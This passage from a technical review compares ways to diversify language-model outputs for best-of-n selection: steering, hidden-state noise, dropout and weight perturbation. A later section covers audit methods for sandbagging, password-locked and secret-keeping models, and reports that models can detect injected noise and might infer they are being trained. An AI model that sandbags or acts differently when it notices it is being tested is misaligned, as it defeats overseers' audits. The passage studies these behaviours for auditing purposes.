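The main results are coverage figures for two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialised in maths. For a fair comparison, the table takes each method at its own best temperature out of the five tested, from 0.2 to 1.0:

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
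| Qwen2.5-1.5B | sampling | 55.8 | 30.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SPREAD | 57.6 | 30.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | sampling | 84.6 | 51.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SPREAD | 85.4 | 52.3 | 26.7 |

On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, the gains range from 0.1 to 1.8 points, or from one problem to nine. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, both gains are one extra problem. The comparison slightly favours SPREAD, because its score is the best of ten settings (two values of C at five temperatures), while the sampling score is the best of five. With C fixed at 10, SPREAD trails sampling by 0.6 points for the general model on OlympiadBench. All the results come from one random seed, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

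Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1-mini to count the distinct approaches in each pool. On the two larger benchmarks, SPREAD and sampling differed by at most about 0.1 approaches at every temperature. SPREAD had a large lead only on AIME, and most of that lead depended on unexpectedly low counts for sampling. For the maths model, the sampling count fell from 6.17 approaches at a temperature of 0.4 to 3.50 at 0.6, although a higher temperature normally makes answers more varied. SPREAD's count stayed near six or seven at all temperatures.

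### STARS: new directions at every token

Zhu and colleagues, an overlapping team, designed STARS to push harder and more often. At each token, the method collects the attention outputs of all n runs at one layer, before the layer adds them to the hidden states. It then maximises

log det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)], with VᵀV = αI

where H now holds these attention outputs. The constraint gives every steering vector the same length and puts each at right angles to all the others. The up-and-down pushes in the two-run example would break this rule, because they lie along the same line. Each run instead gets a direction that no other run uses.

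Solving this problem fully at every token would take too long, so STARS instead picks n random directions at right angles to one another and to every attention output, then improves them with a single step whose size comes from a formula. In simulations, this step came within about 2% of the result of a full search. It moves the vectors toward the attention outputs, so it partly strengthens what those outputs already contain.

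Steering can make a rare output much more likely. In a small experiment, Zhu and colleagues told a model to roll a die and print only the result. Without steering, the model gave 2 or 3 about 86% of the time, and the probability of a 6 was about one in a million. With STARS at a very high strength, the probability of a 6 rose to 3.4%, and no face had a probability above 36%. Ordinary sampling would need hundreds of thousands of attempts for a good chance of a 6. However, most alternative answers to a maths problem are wrong, whereas every face of a die is an acceptable answer.

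#### Writing software tests

TestEval is a benchmark in which a model writes 20 tests for each program. It measures line coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs, which is different from coverage of problems. Zhu and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of steering, one with random vectors and one that pushes each run away from the average of the pool. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1.0:

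| Method | Valid syntax | Tests that ran | Line coverage, one test | Line coverage, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sampling | 18.1 | 11.9 | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| random vectors, C = 0.5 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
| away from the average, C = 0.5 | 83.1 | 58.1 | 69.5 | 74.3 |
| STARS, C = 0.1 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 80.5 | 86.8 |
| STARS, C = 0.5 | 72.2 | 41.9 | 82.2 | 91.1 |

STARS raised line coverage by 31 points when the benchmark counted all 20 tests per program, but variety among the tests cannot explain all of the gain. More than four-fifths of the unsteered tests were not valid code, and steering made many more of them valid. The gain was still 25 points when the benchmark counted only one test per program. (That test cannot have been picked at random from the 20, since only 12% of the sampled tests ran.)

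The unsteered model's share of valid tests rose with temperature, from 8% at 0.2 to 18% at 1.0, and its line coverage rose from 5% to 60%. Higher temperature usually produces more broken code, so the model's preferred output may have had a systematic fault, such as a formatting error, that any disturbance could fix. Coverage was still rising at 1.0, the highest temperature tried with this model, so the best result from sampling may be above 60%.

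The best evidence that STARS adds useful variety is its comparison with the push away from the average. The push produced more valid tests than STARS and more tests that ran, but its line coverage was 17 points lower. Its working tests must therefore have been concentrated on fewer programs or fewer lines than those from STARS.

On Gemma-1.1-2B, by contrast, steering reduced the share of syntactically valid tests from 89.9% to 79.8% at a temperature of 1.0 and C = 0.5. But the share that ran rose from 1.0% to 3.8%, and line coverage rose from 5.4% to 34.8%. With 20 tests per program, about 0.8 tests worked on average instead of 0.2. One test per program accounted for almost all of the line coverage (33.8 of the 34.8 points), so the steered pool did better mainly because more programs had a working test. Higher temperatures did not close the gap. Between 0.2 and 2.0, line coverage peaked at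 12.5% for sampling and 40.0% for STARS.

Some of the published numbers conflict. For Qwen3 at C = 0.1, every STARS figure at a temperature of 1.0 is identical to the one at 0.8, which is probably a copying error. Sampling from Gemma at a temperature of 1.0 has 5.4% line coverage in one table and 0% in another. Small errors like these would not erase the main gains, but those gains come from two small models and one random seed.

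#### Generating scientific ideas

In LiveIdeaBench, models write short scientific ideas about a keyword. Zhu and colleagues generated four ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them from 0 to 10. For "periodic table", all four sampled ideas were interactive periodic table apps. The steered pool included one such app, a system for predicting reactions, a table of quantum states, and a plan to match genetic variations to medical treatments using the structure of the periodic table. The last idea is different from the sampled ones but makes little scientific sense.

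Across three random seeds with Qwen2.5-3B, STARS at C = 0.5 raised the score for variety from 2.60 to 5.08 at a temperature of 0.2. Raising the temperature to 1.0 brought ordinary sampling to 5.27. At that temperature STARS reached 5.75, but the originality of individual ideas fell from 6.01 to 5.75. The overall score hardly changed, at 5.83 against 5.81, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. Steering produced somewhat more varied pools of about the same average quality. Whether best-of-n would benefit depends on the quality of the best idea in each pool, which these averages do not measure.

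### Setting the strength and the layer

The three methods steer with very different strengths. In STARS, each steering vector has length √C·‖H‖, where ‖H‖ is the largest singular value of H. This is at least the length of the longest attention output, and √n times that length if all n outputs are the same. When 20 runs still have identical attention outputs, C = 0.5 adds a vector about three times as long as the output it modifies. SPREAD adds a vector well under 1% as long as a typical hidden state. Because ‖H‖ grows with the number of similar runs, a STARS setting tuned with four candidates may be too strong with 20.

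Liu and colleagues give an example in which a moderate intervention works better than none or a stronger one. They use a variant of their method that controls how strongly a model criticises its own earlier answer. The problem asks how many notes were in a package, and the right answer is 163. At strength 0 the model repeated its wrong answer of 94, at 0.5 it found 163, and at 1 it criticised the earlier solution but arrived at 243. Voting over three strengths beat a fixed instruction to reflect by an average of 2.6 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama.

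Each steering vector also needs its own strength. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics unrelated to the question and found that the same strength reduced some answers to gibberish and barely affected others. They tuned each vector separately with a form of bisection, raising the strength when answers scored above a target and lowering it when they scored below. Most answers either stayed on topic or went completely off it, so the scores were noisy and estimating an average took many answers.

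Their target was an average score of 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers, because they wanted to study models under heavy disturbance. A pool for best-of-n needs a much gentler setting. In the earlier example with eight candidates, a drop of 1.4 points in average accuracy was enough to cancel the benefit of mixed success rates. A sensible way to tune is:

1. Express each strength as a fraction of the length of the hidden state, and try values that double from one to the next.
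2. At each strength, generate a pool of the intended size for a set of tuning problems. Record the share of usable answers, the accuracy of a single answer, and coverage.
3. Keep the strength with the best selected accuracy if the selector is already known, or the best coverage if it is not.
4. Tune the temperature of the unmodified model on the same problems, and compare the two pools on new ones.

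The tuning set has to be large enough to distinguish between the settings. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues compared all 28 layers on AIME 2024 alone, which has 30 problems, so one lucky answer moves coverage by 3.3 points. SPREAD's largest gain on the two bigger benchmarks was 1.8 points when each method ran at its best temperature, so chance could have decided much of the layer ranking.

These studies show no simple rule for choosing a layer. Zhu and colleagues tried every layer on a tenth of the TestEval data and ranked the layers by valid syntax, working tests, correct assertions and two measures of code coverage. With layers numbered from zero, layer 3 of 18 was best for Gemma, layer 16 was second, and layers 10 and 12 were the worst. For Qwen3-1.7B, layer 6 of 28 was best and layer 12 was in the top ten, but layer 13 was second to last. Layer and strength therefore need to be tuned together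 for each model. The final test should exclude the tenth of the data used for tuning, since a layer chosen on those problems has an advantage on them.

The effect of steering also depends on where in the layer the vectors are added. Zhu and colleagues tried adding them to the attention outputs and also later, after the layer's small neural network. On Gemma at a temperature of 1.0 and C = 0.1, the later position gave 33.5% line coverage, compared with 10.0% for the attention outputs, and slightly more valid syntax. At C = 0.5, the later position ruined nearly every answer. The team chose the attention outputs because stronger steering was workable there, but weak steering at the later position worked about as well as strong steering at the attention outputs and damaged less code.

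### When steering fails

Incoherence is the easiest failure to notice. When Zhu and colleagues steered Gemma at the later position with C = 0.5, the rate of valid syntax fell from 89.9% to 26.4% and only 0.02% of the tests ran. Damage is harder to spot when the text stays fluent. In maths, steering can make a candidate's arithmetic worse without making it less readable, so the accuracy of single answers also needs checking.

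Steering can also change the hidden states without usefully changing the output, so that the model gives the same answers as before or makes the same mistakes in different words. Measuring the volume of the hidden states can't detect this, because the steering vectors are designed to increase that volume. Counting distinct final answers is a better test. SPREAD's counts of approaches barely changed on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which suggests that its steering was often too weak to have much effect.

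Sometimes a model starts to give a wrong answer, then corrects itself while the steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They steered models with features unrelated to the question, taken from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states into many separate features. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

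Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of all answers its last attempt was better than its first. Steering it with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. In four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarts led to a better last attempt in less than 1% of answers. The five models also differ in family and training, so the experiment cannot show that size causes the difference.

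Much of the correction responds to the text already written. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering still on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of matched cases, and about half of those restarts helped.

On-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement after a restart. The steered model's continuations scored 8.7 for staying on topic with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The rest of the improvement may come from the wording of the correction, or from processes inside the model that counteract the steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut the number of restarts by a quarter, while switching off random features did not reduce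 successful restarts.

A candidate that corrects itself can still be useful for best-of-n, because its final answer may be right. But it may have returned to the reasoning the unmodified model would have used, which makes the answer longer and adds little variety to the pool. At the rate McKenzie and colleagues measured, successful restarts would affect fewer than one candidate in 25. Their count excludes responses that drift back to the topic without an explicit correction. It also comes from irrelevant steering, which is easier to recognise as a mistake than steering toward a different method of solving the problem.

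The prompt can make resistance much more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers with restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Such instructions may undo some of the variety that steering is meant to create, so anyone building a steered pool should check the prompt for them.

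## Building the pool with random noise or dropout in hidden states

Random noise and dropout are simpler to set up than steering, which requires finding a useful direction through contrasting prompts or optimisation during generation. Each candidate gets its own random disturbance, and the experimenter chooses only its strength and where in the model to apply it. But the disturbances aren't directed towards better answers, and they improve coverage on a problem only if they raise the average success rate on that problem.

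### How noise and dropout change a hidden state

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every entry of the hidden state:

h'ᵢ = hᵢ + εᵢ

where each εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Dropout sets each entry to zero with probability p and usually enlarges the remaining ones to compensate:

h'ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ / (1 − p)

where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. At p = 0.5, for example, (2, −1, 4, 3) might become (4, 0, 0, 6).

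Over many draws, both methods leave the average of each entry unchanged. Gaussian noise disturbs every entry equally, while dropout disturbs large entries more, with variance hᵢ²p/(1 − p). The total change from dropout is therefore typically √(p/(1 − p)) times as long as h, which is a third of its length at p = 0.1 and its full length at p = 0.5. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d in a hidden state with d entries, whatever the length of h. With σ = 0.1 and d = 1,536, that length is 3.9, which would heavily distort a hidden state of length 4 but hardly affect one of length 400.

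Most of that length doesn't help change one particular behaviour. Along any single direction, such as a steering vector for careful reasoning, the noise typically moves the hidden state by only σ, which is 1/39 of the noise's total length in this example. Noise therefore has to be much longer than a steering vector to have the same effect on that behaviour, and its components in other directions can do damage.

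### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Internal noise is most clearly useful in latent reasoning models, which do not write their reasoning down. Such a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input several times before writing an answer. Each of these hidden states is called a thought. The model samples no tokens while it reasons, so every run on the same question produces the same thoughts. If the model also writes its answer without sampling, its success rate on a problem is either 0 or 1, and any disturbance that sometimes leads to the right answer improves coverage on the problems the model fails.

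In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, You, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both dropout and random noise. They applied dropout in every layer, after the feed-forward network, and added Gaussian noise to each thought as it passed to the next step. The main tests used COCONUT, CODI and CoLaR. COCONUT and CODI are built on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and have six thoughts per question, while CoLaR is built on a one-billion-parameter Llama. The benchmarks were GSM8K, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and the arithmetic set MultiArith.

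Coverage kept rising up to 64 runs for all three models, though each further run added less. COCONUT did much worse than CODI with one run but had almost caught up at 64. Dropout covered more problems than Gaussian noise at nearly every pool size. You et al. tuned p and σ to maximise coverage at 64 runs, so the curves show each method at its best. They say one fixed setting per type of model does almost as well, and recommend dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3 for models based on GPT-2 but only 0.01 to 0.03 for those based on the small Llama.

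The extra coverage led to few additional correct answers after selection. On GSM8K, at least one of four COCONUT runs was correct on 46.7% of problems, compared with 34.0% for one undisturbed run, but best-of-4 selection by a judge trained to score hidden thoughts reached only 34.5% accuracy. A GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning scored 42.9% with one answer and covered 50.7% with four. You et al. write that COCONUT with several runs outperforms written reasoning, but this is true only when its four-run coverage is compared with the accuracy of a single written answer.

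#### Moderate variety works best

You et al. measured variety as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the thoughts of each pair of runs, averaged over pairs and steps. Coverage peaked at a moderate level of variety. Beyond that level, it fell sharply with dropout but held steady or even improved with Gaussian noise.

They explain this with maps of the thoughts for one easy question and one hard one. Gaussian noise scattered the thoughts evenly around the undisturbed one, whereas dropout shifted them together in particular directions. On the easy question, the correct thoughts were close to the undisturbed one, so thoughts with added noise usually stayed among them, while strong dropout moved thoughts away. On the hard question, the correct thoughts were farther away, and dropout reached them more often. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on two questions and a mapping technique,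 t-SNE, that distorts distances. The two disturbances also entered the model at different places, which alone could make them behave differently.

#### Larger models gain less

You and colleagues also ran dropout on newer latent reasoning models, including two sizes of Render-of-Thought (RoT). The coverage figures, in percent, vary widely:

| Model | Test | One undisturbed run | 8 runs | 16 runs |
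|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-SFT, 1B | GSM8K | 44.5 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| RoT, 2B | GSM8K | 23.3 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| RoT, 2B | MATH-500 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| RoT, 4B | GSM8K | 37.5 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| RoT, 4B | MATH-500 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

On MATH-500, 16 runs of the 4-billion-parameter RoT model solved eight or nine more problems out of 500 than one run did, and the last eight runs added only one of these. Most of the runs must have repeated answers already in the pool or given wrong ones. The dropout rate may have been too low for RoT, or the model's answers may depend little on the exact content of its thoughts. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, since the 2-billion-parameter RoT gained about as little as the larger one.

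Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) argue in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* that current methods rarely meet five requirements for an effective thought, one of which is that a new draw should lead to different reasoning. They train their own model to turn a random starting vector into a thought, so different starting vectors can lead to different reasoning without any added perturbation.

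### Stronger noise does not mean better candidates

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, compared dropout with ordinary token sampling on the same model, a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning. For each GSM8K question they generated 32 lines of reasoning. After each one, they measured the log-odds the model gave to the first token of the correct answer, and compared them with the log-odds after the undisturbed reasoning. A gain of 1.09 roughly triples the odds. The table gives the largest gain among the 32 runs, averaged over questions, and a measure of how far the runs shifted the model's answers in any direction:

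| Model | Source of variety | Best gain | Questions with a gain above 0.5 | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | token sampling, T = 1 | 9.94 | 62% | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | dropout, p = 0.1 | 9.64 | 58% | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | dropout, p = 0.5 | 3.89 | 57% | 0.67 |
| COCONUT | dropout, p = 0.1 | 1.09 | 61% | 0.05 |
| COCONUT | dropout, p = 0.5 | −0.87 | 40% | 0.28 |
| COCONUT | Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 0.34 | 51% | 0.20 |
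| COCONUT | learned noise | 1.84 | 82% | 0.11 |

On GPT-2, mild dropout came close to token sampling but did not beat it. Strong dropout shifted the answers more than twice as far as mild dropout and helped much less. On COCONUT, strong dropout was so harmful that even the best of 32 runs was, on average, worse than the run without dropout. The comparison covers only one temperature, two dropout rates and a very small model, but it provides no evidence that random disturbance improves on output sampling where both are available.

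The learned noise in the last row comes from a small network that takes the current thought as input and predicts the mean and spread of the noise to add to it. Wang, Bai and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning on 20,000 problems and left the reasoning model unchanged. The learned noise gave the highest coverage in moderate and large pools, both on COCONUT and on a version of CODI. On COCONUT the mean and spread were similar in size, so part of the benefit comes from steering the thought in a predicted direction rather than from randomness.

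Fixed Gaussian noise often produced more distinct answers than the learned noise in medium-sized pools, but it covered fewer problems. However, its σ of 1 may have been too high. You et al. recommend a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for GPT-2 models and 0.01 to 0.03 for models built on the small Llama, as CODI was in this experiment. The σ used was therefore at least 33 times the recommended value.

With learned or fixed Gaussian noise, coverage could fall slightly when the pool went from one undisturbed run to two disturbed ones. Keeping one undisturbed run in every pool prevents this, because coverage then cannot drop below that run's accuracy.

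### Noise in models that write their reasoning

Ordinary text models can already vary their answers through temperature. Two lines of work have tested whether noise in the hidden states improves on temperature alone, for writing stories and for detecting false answers.

#### Varied stories in simple language

In *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026) used five small models to generate short Arabic stories for early reading tests, which need varied plots but simple words. They added Gaussian noise to the hidden states after each selected layer. For each model, they set the noise's standard deviation to 0.175 times the typical size of a hidden-state entry. They faded the noise from full strength to zero over the course of each story, so that it could change the plot early without spoiling the ending.

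Each setting produced 50 stories. The Vendi score measures variety as roughly the number of clearly different stories in a set. Noise raised it in all five models, from 4.71 to 7.09 for Jais but only from 8.47 to 8.61 for Fanar. No story degenerated into repetition or nonsense. A GPT-5.3 judge scored quality out of 10, and the average rose from 7.97 to 8.33 for Fanar but fell from 8.08 to 6.97 for Jais and from 4.64 to 3.67 for Phi-4-mini. These averages don't show whether the best story in each pool improved.

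Raising the temperature to 1.8 worked much worse on most models. At least 80% of AceGPT's stories and half of Phi-4-mini's became unusable, and the reading level of ALLaM's stories rose from grade 3 to grade 5 or 6. On Jais, however, it scored 6.37 for variety and 8.18 for quality when sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens. Noise gave more variety there but lost more than a point of quality.

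The comparison puts temperature sampling at a disadvantage. Khalid and colleagues scaled the noise to each model but tested no temperatures between 1.0 and 1.8, and they acknowledge that tuning each model separately would change the figures. A temperature of 1.3 might have varied the plots while keeping the stories simple. The results show that mild internal noise is safer than extreme temperature, but not that it is better than well-tuned sampling.

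The share of ruined stories also depended on where the noise was added. The same kind of noise in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, ruined all of Phi-4-mini's stories and 22% of ALLaM's and Fanar's. Noise in the attention outputs ruined 28% of ALLaM's stories and 34% of Fanar's. When Khalid and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attention noise according to how narrowly the model's attention was focused, the share fell to 2% or less in every model.

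#### Finding questions the model gets wrong

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, combined noise with token sampling. They reasoned that small internal changes should not alter an answer the model has learned. To generate each of ten answers to a question, they drew one random vector, added it at every token in roughly the top third of the layers, and sampled the tokens at temperature 0.5. They measured how much the ten final answers varied.

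On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, a question counted as hallucinated if most of its ten answers were wrong. When a hallucinated question was compared with one the model usually answered correctly, the hallucinated one showed more disagreement 71.6% of the time without noise and 76.1% with noise, counting ties as half. Changing the temperature alone did not match this improvement. The best result without noise was 72.4%, at T = 0.8, and adding noise at that temperature raised it to 79.0%. Gains across five models on GSM8K ranged from about 2 to 7 points, but they were under 2 points on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

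Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 24.1%, or about six questions out of 1,319. Adding noise helped far more with detecting unreliable answers than with producing correct ones. A user can treat high disagreement as a reason to distrust the whole pool, but cannot use it to choose a candidate.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues drew each entry of the noise uniformly between 0 and a maximum α, so the noise averaged α/2 rather than zero. Its standard deviation was only 0.29α. All ten runs therefore shared an upward shift that was larger than the differences between them, and some of the effect may come from that shift.

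### Answers that a model withholds

Auditors sometimes need an answer that the model could give but almost never does. Sampling more may not help, because training can leave almost no probability on that answer. Another option is fuzzing, which adds random disturbances to the hidden states in the hope of revealing hidden behaviour and is named after a technique for finding software bugs. Suppose the model gives the true answer once in 10,000 attempts, and one of 100 random vectors raises this to 5%. Sampling 64 answers with each of the 100 vectors gives a 96% chance of finding the truth at least once, compared with 47% for 6,400 ordinary samples. The auditor still has to recognise the true answer among thousands of false ones.

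An auditor can also train the directions instead of drawing them at random. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced a method for this known as MELBO. It adds a vector v of fixed length R at an early layer and adjusts it to change a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, it maximises

‖z(v) − z(0)‖, with ‖v‖ = R

where z(v) stands for the later hidden states with v added and z(0) for those without it. The method needs no examples of the wanted behaviour. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the auditor can force them to be at right angles to one another to find more behaviours.

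Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the ordinary answer, if they changed it at all. This fits the arithmetic above, since very little of a random vector points in any direction the model uses. One trained vector, learned from a single arithmetic prompt, raised the accuracy of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar problems from 11% to 63% by making it reason step by step. This shows that the method can find a useful behaviour without guidance, although prompting the model to show its working might have had the same effect.

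#### Random noise against trained directions

Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared MELBO vectors, random vectors and no intervention. The vectors were added at layer 7 of 28. All three conditions used a sampling temperature of 1, so the answers varied even without an intervention.

One test used example questions in which a small square marked the right option, followed by a question in which the square marked a wrong one. Qwen usually chose the marked option without mentioning the square in its explanation. Across 64 answers per vector, both kinds of vector made Qwen mention the square more often, and the trained vectors were more effective. In a control without the square, no answer mentioned one, so the vectors were not simply making the word more likely.

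In another test, Qwen was told to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise and trained vectors both clearly restored correct arithmetic when the model answered immediately. They helped only moderately when it reasoned step by step, partly because Qwen then often ignored the instruction anyway. Both also made the model more likely to mention fiction when a four-year-old asked how Santa makes gifts.

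These are easy cases, because the concealment came from a prompt or a mild habit. A harder test used a password-locked model, which its developers had trained to solve maths problems properly only when the prompt contains a password. On 32 problems from MATH, random noise brought no improvement at temperature 0, and even the best of 100 random vectors brought only a small improvement at temperature 1.

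Some of that small gain could be luck. If 100 useless vectors were each tried once on 32 problems, and every answer had a 10% chance of being right, the best vector would score 25% or more about two times in three. Checking the winning vector on new problems would show whether the gain was real.

A weak effect could still be useful if training amplified it. The experimenters generated 640 answers with noise, kept 64 for fine-tuning, and repeated the process with various layers and noise levels. Adding noise never really helped compared with the same training without it. Earlier work had partly unlocked password-locked models by adding noise to the weights, and a vector found with a later version of MELBO raised one such DeepSeek model's MATH score from 3% to 23%. Directions shaped by training therefore seem more promising than random ones for long, complex answers.

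#### What a gain reveals about the model

If noise improves a model's performance, an auditor may suspect the model of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested this inference on models with and without a password lock. Models that had fallen further below their original pretrained version improved more under noise, and this gap explained about 55% of the variation in improvement. The trend was almost the same for the unlocked models, which were not sandbagging, so noise seems to recover ability that fine-tuning has suppressed for any reason. It also worked on some longer tasks, including tic-tac-toe and a set of hacking puzzles.

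Secrets were harder to extract with noise. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), auditors read answers from three models trained to keep a secret. The researchers used the best combination of layer and noise level they found for each model, but noise did not significantly improve the auditors' success rate. Raising the sampling temperature helped slightly, so output sampling was a marginally better source of variety here. For a model that knew the user's gender and hid it, less coherent answers sometimes contained gendered words.

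### Models can detect the disturbance

Fuzzing works as an audit only if the disturbed model's behaviour reveals something about the normal model. An auditor may hope that noise disrupts the model's concealment but leaves its other behaviour intact. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that models can often detect the noise, which complicates such audits.

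Researchers tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two sentences, and the researchers applied dropout or Gaussian noise in every layer while the model read one of them. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, all eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The models could identify the disturbed sentence at strengths that still let them answer simple questions about the sentences correctly at least 95% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, these strengths ranged from a dropout rate just above 0.06 to 0.46.

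The models were less reliable when given only one sentence. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbances tested, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time. No model wrongly answered yes more than 17.1% of the time to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the models were not simply saying yes to everything. Olmo-3.1-32B rarely reported a disturbance, even though it could usually pick out the disturbed sentence from a pair.

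Disturbing only the first third of the layers made the disturbed sentence slightly easier to identify, so limiting noise to early layers would not hide it. Olmo could already identify the sentence better than chance after pretraining, before it had learned to follow instructions, and later versions exceeded 95%. Two Qwen models could also name the type of disturbance. When dropout was labelled "masking" and noise was labelled "jitter", Qwen3-32B recognised strong Gaussian noise as jitter 86.7% of the time.

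It is still unclear how a model detects random noise in its hidden states. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, adding a vector for a specific concept at one of ten positions in the text. Across three model families, they found a small group of attention heads in the middle layers that affects whether the model reports a change, and another group in a later layer that helps it identify the position. Random noise doesn't represent a concept, so other parts of the model may be involved in detecting it.

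These findings make an answer produced under noise weaker evidence of how a model normally behaves. The model may be partly responding to the disturbance, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it interrupted itself under heavy steering. Developers also use dropout in training, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a model able to recognise it might infer that it is being trained and change its behaviour. They did not test this. Their models answered direct questions with a single token, so the experiments also do not show that a model notices noise without being asked, or acts on it during a long answer.

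An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by looking for claims that outside evidence can confirm, and by repeating the test where there is nothing to reveal, as in the control without the square. The uncertainty matters less in best-of-n if an exact checker picks the answer, because a correct proof or program is just as useful even if the model noticed the noise.

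## Checking whether the gain needs an internal change at all

If a pool built with an internal intervention beats ordinary sampling, the gain may come from the change inside the model, the variety it creates, the selection of good settings, or the vote over many answers. One way to find out is to keep the selection and the vote the same and move the random change from inside the model to its output. Two papers together provide this test for random noise in the weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reported large gains from such noise and credited them to expert models close to the original. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then obtained similar gains without changing the model's weights.

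### RandOpt: noise in every weight

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make N perturbed copies of the model, θᵢ = θ + σεᵢ, where θ is the full list of weights, every entry of εᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution, and σ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 example problems with known answers.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores.
4. On a new question, have each of the K copies write one answer, always taking its most likely token, and return the majority answer.

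Gan and Isola describe the search as "essentially Best-of-N in weight-space", but it selects interventions rather than answers. Each copy of the model keeps its perturbation, so its score on the examples can carry over to new questions. The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50.

To measure how often noise helps, Gan and Isola perturbed each Qwen2.5 model 500 times. On GSM8K, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. They conclude that a dense "thicket" of task experts surrounds large pretrained models. However, if the scores are noisy, a copy with no real improvement would still match or beat the original about half the time. Copies that beat the original by a clear margin, such as 5%, also became more common with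 size, which is better evidence.

They also argue that the copies are specialists. They ranked 500 copies on seven tasks and computed

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks)

D is 0 if the same copies score best on every task and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, and copies that did best on one task often did worse on others. But random scoring errors also push D toward 1, so a high D is weak evidence that copies specialize unless each copy's scores are reliable.

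Finally, they claim that RandOpt is competitive with standard training for the same training computation. On Countdown, it raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 85.0%. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods, reached 69.0% and 68.5%. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly move the weights toward noise that scored well, reached 71.0%. But RandOpt used 50 answers per question, while the other methods used one. When the model trained by evolution strategies also voted over 50 answers, it beat RandOpt on OlympiadBench (44.7% against 35.4%) but not on Countdown (75.6% against 85.0%) or MATH-500 (62.0% against 73.7%).

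The claim that the weight noise matters depends mostly on another baseline, voting over samples from the unmodified OLMo model. Gan and Isola report that this baseline scored 66.8% on Countdown, 18 points below RandOpt.

### Moving the noise to the output

Dufour and colleagues call the general procedure perturb-select-vote. They kept the selection and the vote and changed only where they added the noise. They reproduced the gains using Gan and Isola's released code. Their final accuracies were within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks and 6.8 points higher on Countdown.

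The first experiment added noise to only one layer. On Countdown, the unmodified OLMo model scored 66.6%, and noise in all the weights raised this to 90.8%. Noise in any one layer recovered much of the gain, and later layers worked best. Even noise in one component of the first layer, such as a single attention matrix, recovered 85% to 103% of the gain. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a coordinated change across the network.

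Next they left the whole model frozen and added noise to its logits:

z'(v) = z(v) + σε(v)

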